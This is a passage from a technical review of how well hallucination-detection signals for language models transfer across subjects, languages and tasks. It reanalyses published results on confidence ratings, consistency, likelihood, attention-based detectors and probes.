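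| Model | Accuracy: Bios, WildHallu | Calibration error: Bios, WildHallu | Average rating: Bios, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48%, 66% | 27%, 5% | about 74%, at most 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 40%, 63% | 45%, 20% | about 85%, at most 83% |
| Qwen2 7B | 50%, 70% | 42%, 8% | about 92%, at most 78% |

Accuracy was 18 to 23 points higher on WildHallu, but the average confidence rating apparently didn't rise for any of the three models. These figures are the best evidence so far for the prediction that stated confidence changes too little when accuracy changes. They are rough, because the accuracies are averaged over answers and the calibration errors over claims.

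Consistency's calibration error, by contrast, stayed between 6% and 14% for every model on every dataset, so its average must have followed accuracy fairly closely. On Bios, consistency had a lower calibration error than ratings for all seven models, but on LongFact and on WildHallu, ratings had the lower error for six of the seven. A developer who picked the best-calibrated signal on biographies would usually have picked the wrong one for the other datasets, mainly because accuracy differed between datasets.

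### Likelihood on open topics

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) includes claim-level likelihood signals in its comparison of biographies with LongFact. The comparison covers 50 people and 50 LongFact topics, with five answers drawn for each prompt. The averages below exclude GPT-4o, whose token probabilities weren't available, and cover the other five models, which had between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

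| Signal | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claim entailment | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| IUQ | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Scores for claim-conditioned probability and entailment both fell by about 0.12 from biographies to LongFact, but claim-conditioned probability had started much closer to 0.5, the score for guessing. It kept about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, while entailment kept almost two thirds. Plain perplexity, the other likelihood signal, was slightly ahead of claim-conditioned probability on LongFact, reversing their order on biographies, but both were so close to 0.5 that the order hardly matters. Entailment also overtook closeness centrality outside biographies, as it did in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

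The IUQ method checks consistency across samples and also asks the model direct questions. It lowers a claim's score if the model's separate answers contradict the claim or the statements that led up to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B called him an Irish architect and made up a firm, a tower and two awards. Three of the five samples supported "architect", but only one supported each award. This matches the earlier prediction that consistency would catch invented titles more easily than a plausible wrong profession. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

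Direct questions also helped on LongFact, but less than on biographies. All the models contradicted themselves less often on LongFact. By Qwen2's own estimate, 70% of its separate answers fitted its claims on biographies, compared with 95% on LongFact. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models were more consistent on LongFact because it covers popular topics, while FActScore mainly contains lesser-known people.

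### Is the subject responsible, or the range of popularity?

That suggestion could also explain much of the difference in AUROC. The people in FActScore range from obscure to famous. Bouchard and colleagues chose the science and geography subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and Fan and colleagues hand-picked LongFact topics with their own pages, such as the Watts riots and the International Monetary Fund. Both studies therefore differ from FActScore in subject and also cover a narrower range of popularity.

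A wide range of popularity raises pooled AUROC for any signal that tends to be lower on obscure people, as the earlier arithmetic showed. To see whether this effect is large enough, suppose half of the biography claims are about well-known people and 90% true, and half are about lesser-known people and 53% true. Overall accuracy is then 71.5%, close to the real figure. Both claims come from the same group in 41.6% of the true-false pairs. If entailment ranks those pairs no better than it ranks science and geography claims, it can still reach its biography score:

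0.416 × 0.686 + 0.584 × 0.823 = 0.766

It would have to get 82% of the pairs from different groups right. A score based only on popularity would get 89% of them right, so 82% is possible. Consistency falls with popularity, as the SPANUQ training data showed. The mix of people could account for the whole fall of 0.08, with no loss of quality within either group.

Several results fit this account. Stated confidence fell least, and its average seems to follow accuracy only weakly, so mixing famous and obscure people would do little to raise its AUROC. Consistency fell less on WildHallu than on LongFact, and WildHallu's entities, which come from user conversations, probably cover a wider range of popularity than LongFact's topics. The four parts of the science and geography set also gave results similar to each other, but if the subject itself were responsible, scientific laws and mountains should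 differ from each other as well as from people.

GPT-4o's entailment AUROC fell far less than most other models' in both studies, from 0.72 to 0.70 in one and from 0.73 to 0.71 in the other. After excluding refusals, Fan and colleagues kept 235 of its 250 biographies and all 250 of its LongFact answers. If GPT-4o declined to write about the most obscure people, the remaining biographies covered a narrower range of popularity.

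The whole-answer results are harder to explain this way. If the science and geography answers varied less in accuracy, every signal's correlation with accuracy should have shrunk. The correlation for entailment fell by more than half, but the correlations for the two non-contradiction scores hardly changed.

The fall could have other causes, such as models repeating more of their errors about well-documented subjects, as Cheang and colleagues' results on associated errors would suggest. Bouchard and colleagues divided the number of distinct claims across all samples by the number of claims in the original answer. This ratio fell for every model except GPT-4o. The three models whose ratio fell most also had the largest falls in entailment AUROC, but five models are too few to put much weight on that pattern.

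Labels are another possible cause. If a share *f* of the claims marked false are really true, and score like other true claims, then

measured AUROC = (1 − *f*) × real AUROC + *f*/2

If the biography labels are right and entailment works equally well on both datasets, an *f* of 0.30 on science and geography would be enough to lower entailment's AUROC from 0.766 to 0.686. Long articles should omit fewer true facts, but they also give the checker more text in which to miss one. GPT-4o agreed with the original checker on about 90% of a sample of claims, but this doesn't show that the labels are right, because two checkers that rely on the same article would both reject a true fact it leaves out.

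The range of popularity probably explains a good part of the eight-point fall, but how much is unknown. Researchers could get a better estimate from the existing answers by computing AUROC within each answer, where popularity is constant, or by comparing only people and scientific subjects with articles of similar length. Until someone does, the fall is better treated as a difference between two datasets than as the effect of moving from people to science.

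### Medical answers

There is much less evidence on untrained signals in medicine. In the comparisons above, the closest subject to medicine is the set of 100 nerves. Facts about a nerve's route are very different from advice to a patient, and they come from a stable and well-documented part of medicine.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a review, notes that some areas, including parts of women's health, have limited training data and guidelines that change quickly. If a model has seen little data on a topic, its guesses may vary between samples, and a consistency check could catch them. But if a guideline has changed, the model may have learned the old advice thoroughly. It could then repeat that advice in every sample, assign it a high probability and state it confidently, so all three kinds of untrained signal might miss the error.

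Medical claims are also harder to label. A dose may be right for an adult and wrong for a child, so splitting an answer into single claims can remove the qualifier that made the advice true. A useful comparison would keep those qualifiers with the claims, give the date of the reference guideline, and report common and poorly studied medical conditions separately. Researchers have applied trained detectors and methods with statistical guarantees to medical answers, but those methods need labelled examples.

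### Tasks with exact answers

Labels are much less of a problem when every part of the right answer is known in advance. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built the SALT benchmark from six such tasks. Models multiply matrices, compute another kind of matrix product, predict the output of Python code, work out which logical variables are true, replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, or list every word of a given kind in a passage. The tasks contain about 55,000 separate items, such as one number in a matrix.

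This changes the task as well as the subject, because the model computes or copies instead of recalling facts. It also rules out popularity as an explanation. How hard a task would be for a person did not reliably predict the models' accuracy. They got 68% of items right in the code task but only 38% in the DNA task, which just requires pairing A with T and C with G.

Amit and colleagues tested likelihood signals and stated confidence on 55 models, and likelihood was significantly better at both ranking and calibration. The best likelihood score for ranking was the sum of an item's token log-probabilities, which gives lower scores to longer items. Longer numbers in a matrix may also be harder to compute, so some of the sum's advantage could come from length.

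Even with exact labels, likelihood was weak at finding the wrong item inside an answer. For many models, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.70 when comparing only items from the same answer. Pooled AUROC was significantly better for whole lines, such as a matrix row, than for single items. Noisy labels are therefore not the only reason fine-grained ranking is difficult.

The DNA results are hard to interpret because Amit and colleagues match items strictly by position. If a model skips one letter near the start but gets the rest right, each later letter is compared with the wrong letter and, in a random sequence, is marked right only about a quarter of the time. The model may have good reason to give those letters a high probability. The researchers also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results for some tasks.

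Errors also made later errors more likely. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed earlier letters in a model's DNA answer and had it regenerate a later one. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12 points. A likelihood score for one item doesn't show whether the text before it was correct. Rory Byrne's invented career may similarly have followed from one wrong profession.

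SALT also gives the clearest case of accuracy rising while ranking gets worse. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with models of the same size and design trained to reason before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms and improved calibration error by 61%, but lowered AUROC by 23%. A fall of that size would take an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58. In further analysis, they attributed the better calibration to the higher accuracy and found no separate benefit from reasoning.

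A likely reason for the worse ranking is that a reasoning model reaches a result before it starts the final answer. The researchers scored only the final answer, where the model may be copying that result, so a wrong number can have nearly the same probability as a right one. Prompting the model to reason step by step had a similar but smaller effect.

The best likelihood score for SALT wasn't always the best elsewhere. SALT's ranking of scores by AUROC, measured on whole lines, had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. A score's performance on matrices is therefore little help in choosing one for factual questions.

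## Claim detectors trained on one subject and tested on others

A detector trained on biographies may score lower on other subjects because it fails to generalise. That can't explain the lower scores of untrained signals on those subjects, since they aren't fitted to biographies.

Shelmanov and colleagues had Mistral 7B write 3,300 biographies, then used GPT-4o to split them into 57,671 claims and label each one. They trained several detectors on these claims and tested them on 100 new biographies and on 100 answers about each of seven other subjects: cities, movies, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and historical events.

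### An attention-based detector

Their own detector, UHead, is a network of about 10 million parameters attached to a language model whose weights stay fixed. It scores a claim in four steps:

1. For each token in the answer, it collects the attention weights that link the token to the two tokens before it, from every attention head in every layer. It adds the log-probabilities of the model's likeliest candidates for that position.
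2. It compresses these numbers and adds a marker for whether the token belongs to the claim.
3. A small transformer, one or two layers deep, combines the information across the answer.
4. It averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is false.

Attention to the previous token had almost no correlation with errors in most heads, but in a few heads the correlation was moderate, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

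Shelmanov and colleagues compared UHead with three other trained detectors. SAPLMA is a three-layer network that uses only hidden states. Factoscope combines hidden states with features that track how the candidate next tokens change from layer to layer. Lookback Lens is a logistic model that uses the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the text already generated.

The researchers also gave the UHead network different inputs and measured PR-AUC on biographies kept out of training. Hidden states alone scored 0.58, and attention with token probabilities scored 0.64. Adding hidden states to the other two inputs lowered the score to 0.59. Networks that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

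This fits the researchers' reason for avoiding hidden states, which is that hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic. If the training biographies of jazz musicians happened to contain many errors, a network could learn to flag claims about jazz. Its training score would improve, but it would do worse on a new set of musicians. Attention weights contain less information about the topic, so a network trained on them has fewer such shortcuts to learn.

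### Results on seven other subjects

These are the PR-AUCs for finding Mistral's false claims. A random score gets the share of claims that are false.

| Subject | Random | UHead | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | SAPLMA | Claim-conditioned probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
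| Movies | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Every detector scored lower outside biographies, but so did the random baseline, because Mistral made fewer errors on the other subjects. One way to adjust for this is to measure how far a score gets from its baseline towards a perfect 1:

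rescaled score = (PR-AUC − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

UHead's rescaled score on biographies is (0.66 − 0.29)/0.71, or 0.52. The next table compares the rescaled score on biographies with the average over the other seven subjects.

| Signal | Biographies | Other subjects | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UHead | 0.52 | 0.35 | 66% |
| Factoscope | 0.45 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Lookback Lens | 0.38 | 0.22 | 58% |
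| SAPLMA | 0.35 | 0.24 | 68% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.18 | 0.11 | 58% |

Claim-conditioned probability and token entropy were not trained on the biographies, yet their scores fell by at least as large a proportion on other subjects as the trained detectors' scores did. A lower score on a new subject is therefore not enough to show that a detector failed to transfer, because the claims there may be harder for any signal to rank.

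SAPLMA relies entirely on hidden states and kept the largest share of its score when the subject changed, so the table also doesn't support a general rule that hidden states transfer badly. UHead's advantage outside biographies comes mostly from its higher starting score.

### How much of the fall comes from fewer errors

Rescaling doesn't fully remove the effect of the baseline. In the earlier example of Marta Hollesen's biography, adding two more copies of each true claim left AUROC at 0.67 but lowered PR-AUC, and the rescaled score also fell, from 0.306 to 0.175. A signal can therefore appear to keep only 57% of its quality even when it ranks claims exactly as well as before.

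A rough estimate shows how much this matters for UHead. Suppose its scores for true claims and for false claims form two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between the curves is the same for every subject. A PR-AUC of 0.66 on biographies then implies an AUROC of about 0.82. Keeping that AUROC fixed and changing only the share of false claims gives these expected scores:

| Subject | Expected PR-AUC | Actual PR-AUC |
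|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.41 | 0.37 |

UHead did somewhat worse than expected on cities, artworks and landmarks, and better than expected on movies. On average, it kept 66% of its rescaled score, while an unchanged UHead would have kept about 74%. SAPLMA kept 68%, compared with the 66% predicted by the same method, and claim-conditioned probability kept 50%, compared with a predicted 64%.

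Most of the trained detectors' apparent drop in performance could come from Mistral making fewer errors. The untrained score seems to have lost more of its ranking ability than UHead or SAPLMA did. But this estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not. Shelmanov and colleagues could settle the question by reporting AUROC for the same claims.

All of this evidence comes from well-known entities. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus list famous entities, such as people, cities and books, for the test sets, and they chose relatively famous people for training too. Popularity therefore varies less than it does in FActScore, so it is less likely to explain differences between subjects. But the results are only weak evidence about obscure people or minor landmarks. GPT-4o's labels would also be less reliable for these, because the labelling procedure doesn't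 include looking claims up.

### Changes in the order of the signals

SAPLMA scored higher than claim-conditioned probability on biographies (0.54 to 0.50), lower on inventions (0.35 to 0.38), and the same on movies. The test set for inventions has only about 350 false claims, so sampling error could explain the 0.03 gap. SAPLMA led by 0.12 to 0.15 on books, artworks and landmarks, and those gaps are much less likely to be due to chance. SAPLMA is usually the better choice of the two, even without labels for the new subject.

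Training on more subjects hardly improved UHead. When the researchers added data from every subject except the one under test, its PR-AUC rose by 0.02 on events, by 0.01 each on movies and artworks, and not at all on the other four. They take this as a sign that more diverse data could help further. However, they added at most 700 texts, compared with 3,300 biographies. If UHead had already kept most of its ranking ability, as the estimate above suggests, it also had little room to improve.

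Other detectors have transferred less well, which fits the finding in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that probe directions for different tasks are nearly unrelated. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers that read individual neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when moved to another. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested how well several attention-based detectors transferred between six sources of questions about a supplied text. RAUQ and INTRYGUE, which need few or no labels, still worked on new sources, but detectors that relied on particular heads or a single layer chosen on one source did not. UHead reads every head in every layer, so it may depend less on choices that suit only one subject.

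### Transfer between languages

A change of language leaves the kind of claim the same but changes the words, and often the people too. Shelmanov and colleagues trained detectors on English biographies by Gemma 2 9B and tested them on its biographies in four languages. These are the PR-AUCs:

| Signal | English | Russian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
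| UHead | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Factoscope | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| SAPLMA | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Token entropy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

In Chinese, SAPLMA and Factoscope both scored below claim-conditioned probability and token entropy, by about 0.10, which is too much for sampling error to explain. UHead and Lookback Lens, which use attention, still scored above every untrained score. The Chinese result is the clearest case in these tests of hidden-state detectors losing their lead after a shift, although they kept it in Russian and German.

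UHead transferred about equally well to the other three languages, with rescaled scores between 0.34 and 0.40, compared with 0.38 in English. Its raw PR-AUC was 0.12 higher in Russian than in English, but only because a third of Gemma's Russian claims were false.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found a more general loss with a different kind of detector. They trained a small network to classify short answers as true or false from token probabilities and from layer-to-layer changes in hidden states and attention. They used the same questions in English and Arabic, so the subject matter stayed fixed. Training the detector in one language and testing it in the other lowered AUROC for all six language models, by amounts that varied with the model and the direction. Detectors for Phi-4-mini and Aya transferred best, and those models' internal features for the two languages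 also overlapped most.

The questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Each test set had only about 200 answers, so small differences between the models are unreliable. The researchers had to normalise the features separately for each language because token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic. For that reason alone, a fixed threshold on a likelihood signal would have flagged more text in Arabic.

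Training a detector on labels in the new language seems to recover much of the accuracy it would otherwise lose. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on English lost accuracy on German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors trained on all five languages together were nearly as accurate as those trained on each language separately. UHead gained little from extra subjects, but in that test the training data always left out the subject under test.

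### From LongFact to medical questions

LongFact covers many topics, so a detector trained on it should depend less on the features of any one subject. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes mainly on answers to prompts from LongFact and LongFact++, a larger set for which a language model wrote most of the prompts. They also included some TriviaQA questions. They tested the probes on HealthBench, a held-out set of health questions from patients and professionals.

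They also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds small adjustable matrices to the language model's layers. Unlike a linear probe, it changes the text the model writes unless training restricts it. Each cell gives the AUROC on LongFact, then on HealthBench.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.74, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.65 |
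| Semantic entropy | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.91 |

All three untrained signals dropped by 6 to 11 points on the medical answers, while the probes did not drop at all. For the 8B model, the linear probe's lead over perplexity grew from 9 points to 21. The signals scored the same entities, and AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of entities that are false, so this is strong evidence that signals can lose quality at different rates.

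The HealthBench result is weaker evidence that probes can handle an unfamiliar subject. The probes were trained on LongFact++, which includes questions about medicine, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. HealthBench therefore tested them on a new kind of prompt about a subject already in their training data.

A probe could also score well by learning only that some types of entity, such as references, are often invented. Obeso and colleagues checked this on LongFact++ by computing AUROC separately for dates, people, organisations and other types. AUROC was similar across types, so the probe's score did not come only from recognising them. They did not report the same check for HealthBench.

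The labels also miss some of the errors that matter in medicine. The probes mainly target fabricated names, dates, quantities and references. In one example, Llama described lithium as generally compatible with breastfeeding, which the researchers say overstates its safety. Both terms are real, and the error is in the relation between them. The labelling process sometimes marks the whole phrase containing such an error, but Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as a limitation.

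The probes also miss many of the errors they do target. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities in HealthBench, the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected 58% of the hallucinated ones, and the LoRA probe detected 68%.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, also trained probes on LongFact data and tested them on HealthBench. The AUROC of their linear probe rose from 0.90 to 0.96, and that of a small multilayer network stayed at 0.95. This agrees with Obeso and colleagues, but there are several reasons to give it less weight:

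- Qwen2.5 7B wrote the LongFact answers and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the medical ones, so the writer changed along with the prompts.
- Liang and Wang scored single tokens instead of whole entities, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones above.
- In every row for a probe, the accuracy is identical to the AUROC to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in one of the columns.
- Their untrained baselines did worse than guessing on nearly every dataset. On TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.30, compared with the 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues found with the same Llama model.

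### From long answers to short ones

Probes trained on long answers transfer to short answers better than probes trained on short answers transfer to long ones. Obeso and colleagues trained each linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on either long or short answers. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, probes trained on long answers from LongFact came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

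The ranking of the signals also changed on short answers. In the main experiment, where the probes' training data included TriviaQA questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 for the 8B model and the linear probe had 0.92. On LongFact, the linear probe was ahead of token entropy by 11 points. The short-answer test was probably easy, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

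Liang and Wang found that the type of probe can matter a lot. At a 10% false alarm rate, their linear probe detected 69% of hallucinated tokens on LongFact but only 17% on TriviaQA, while their multilayer network detected about 70% on both.

Asking models about their own sentences also worked less well on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether an answer or sentence contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer that question helped only slightly.

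### Training a model to state its confidence

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) had more success by training a model to give a confidence for each claim as it reasons. In their method, CURE, the model lists its claims and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. After some initial training in this format, the researchers check the claims against search results, and another language model corrects the confidences without changing the claims. They then train the model to prefer the corrected version, which differs from the original mainly in its confidences. Finally, they reward accurate claims but exclude the confidence numbers from that reward.

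Separating the rewards for accuracy and calibration matters because, when Liu and Wang combined them, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

They used training prompts from earlier work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had produced these by showing Llama 4 examples of real user questions and of LongFact questions kept apart from the test set. LongFact is therefore close to the training data, and FActScore's biographies are further away. Liu and Wang also tested on FactBench, a collection of questions that tend to cause hallucinations. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

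| Signal | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, original model | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence after initial fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence after calibration training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence after accuracy training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The fully trained confidence performed almost equally well on all three. The ranking still changed because the original model's token probabilities did much better on biographies than elsewhere, slightly outperforming the trained confidence there. Fan and colleagues also found that likelihood signals worked better on biographies than on LongFact. Both results could be explained by how widely the people in the biographies vary in popularity.

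Liu and Wang instead argue that the original model was well calibrated on biographies because it was often wrong there and gave uniformly low confidence. That could produce a low calibration error, but it can't explain an AUROC of 0.69, since uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either signal, because the two scored different claims. Training raised the share of true claims in biographies from 46% to 66%, so the trained model may have dropped many errors that were easy to detect. With Qwen3-4B, the original model's token probabilities were close to guessing on biographies, at 0.51, while the trained confidence reached 0.67, so the exception for biographies may be specific to Llama.

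Calibration held up less well than ranking. For Llama, the calibration error of the trained confidence was 0.14 on FactBench and 0.19 on biographies. For Qwen, it was 0.14 on FactBench and 0.26 on biographies, and accuracy fell from 80% to 25%.

Qwen's stated confidence did fall along with its accuracy, though. The accuracy and calibration error imply that its average confidence was at least 66% on FactBench and at most 50% on biographies. That is a drop of 16 points or more, whereas the untrained ratings on Bios and WildHallu hardly changed when accuracy changed by about 20 points. But Qwen's accuracy dropped by 56 points, and a reader who relied on its stated confidence would still trust its biographies too much.

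## Whole-answer probes moved between tasks

The claim detectors that Shelmanov and colleagues trained on biographies seem to have kept most of their ranking ability on cities, books and films. Studies of whole-answer probes are often more pessimistic about transfer, but they usually test a larger change. Their probes give one score to an entire answer, often just a name or a number, and researchers move them from one task to another, such as from trivia to arithmetic. These results can help explain why probes perform worse after a move. However, a probe that fails on arithmetic could still work on a new subject such as chemistry, so the results probably overstate what a biography-trained detector would lose on a new subject.

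### Seven sets of questions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* tests transfer between seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions. TriviaQA and SQuAD also cover general topics but come with a passage of text. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic, and GSM8K longer mathematical word problems.

The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong. For each dataset, they trained a logistic probe on the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the answer. They tested every probe on every dataset. The results were similar when they used the preceding token or a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

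Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA worked fairly well on the other two. On BioASQ and the two mathematical sets, probes trained on other datasets did much worse than probes trained on the same set. Of these three, BioASQ comes closest to changing only the subject, since the model still answers factual questions. But its questions may also differ from trivia in form and difficulty, so the drop in performance isn't clearly due to biology.

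*U-Space* (2026) reports a similar problem for five trained methods, including linear probes and small neural networks. The researchers fitted each method on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and used another 256 to choose its settings. Good results on that benchmark often did not carry over to others.

### The angle between two probes

A logistic probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. The further an answer's hidden state lies along that direction, the higher its score. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* agree:

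cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if their directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity also lost less AUROC when the researchers swapped the probes, with a correlation of 0.59.

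The paper calls a cosine below 0.5 "near-orthogonal" and treats the misalignment as the cause of the failed transfers. Both claims are stronger than the data support. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space would almost never have a cosine above 0.06, so some of the probes described as near-orthogonal may be quite similar. With a correlation of 0.59, similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in lost AUROC. The reported p-value of 0.00004 is also too small, because the 42 combinations of training set and test set come from seven probes and so aren't independent.

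The researchers also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These worked about as well as the ordinary probes, and they show which coordinates of the hidden state each task's probe uses. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their coordinates, while most pairs shared less than 15%. Low overlap suggests that two tasks need different information, but doesn't prove it. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe may keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use the same information through different coordinates.

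### Training on several tasks at once

If one task is too narrow, a mixture might teach a probe something more general. The researchers compared five ways of building a linear probe for a target task:

| Probe | Labels from the target task | Result on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target task | all | best |
| Trained on the other six tasks | none | much worse |
| Best weighted sum of the other six probes | used to choose the weights | worse |
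| Trained on all seven tasks | all | slightly worse |
| Plain sum of all seven probes | through the target's own probe | about the same as training on all seven |

The six-task probe matters most to a user because its failure doesn't depend on how researchers measure angles. The researchers also tried a more complex design, with 16 small networks and a gate that chose between them for each answer. After training on six tasks, it did no better on the seventh than a linear probe with the same training data, even when they chose its settings using the seventh task.

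They also take the success of the plain sum as evidence that the directions are perpendicular, since overlapping directions would interfere. However, two identical probes would add up to an equally good probe, so the result rules out opposing directions but not overlapping ones.

One direction can work for every task even when no probe trained on a single task transfers to another. Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, *x* and *y*. On trivia, *x* is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and *y* is always 0. On arithmetic, *y* is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and *x* is always 0. The trivia probe has weights (1, 0), the arithmetic probe has weights (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Each probe gives every answer on the other task the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. But a probe with weights (1, 1) separates right from wrong answers perfectly on both tasks.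 Training on trivia alone could not find this probe, because *y* never changes there.

### Setting a threshold for an unseen task

Because the probes ranked answers poorly on new tasks, the researchers tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted to at most 30% with conformal prediction, a family of methods for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The standard method sets the threshold so that only 30% of the wrong answers in a calibration set pass. The guarantee holds if new wrong answers resemble those in the calibration set, but on a new task they may not. A second version, designed for several tasks, sets a more cautious threshold.

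These are the results on tasks left out of training, averaged over the seven tasks and five repetitions. The middle column gives the 80th percentile of the results.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

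The standard method met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The cautious version usually met it, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers.

The table also gives a rough measure of how much ranking ability survived. The AUROC of an accept-or-reject verdict is

(1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / 2

For the standard conformal threshold, this is (1 + 0.56 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.66. Reducing a score to two values usually lowers its AUROC, so the probes' average was probably a little higher. They performed much worse on unseen tasks, but on average still did much better than guessing.

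### Near-random results on supplied documents

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied answers based on supplied documents and counted anything the documents don't support as a hallucination. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, has three tasks: answering questions from passages, describing a business from structured data, and summarising news.

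The detectors scored well partly because they could tell these tasks apart. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, close to that of the published detectors. The table compares this rule with SAPLMA, a simple logistic probe, and ReDeEP, which combines attention to the document with a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge changes its output.

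| Detector | All tasks pooled | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Logistic probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

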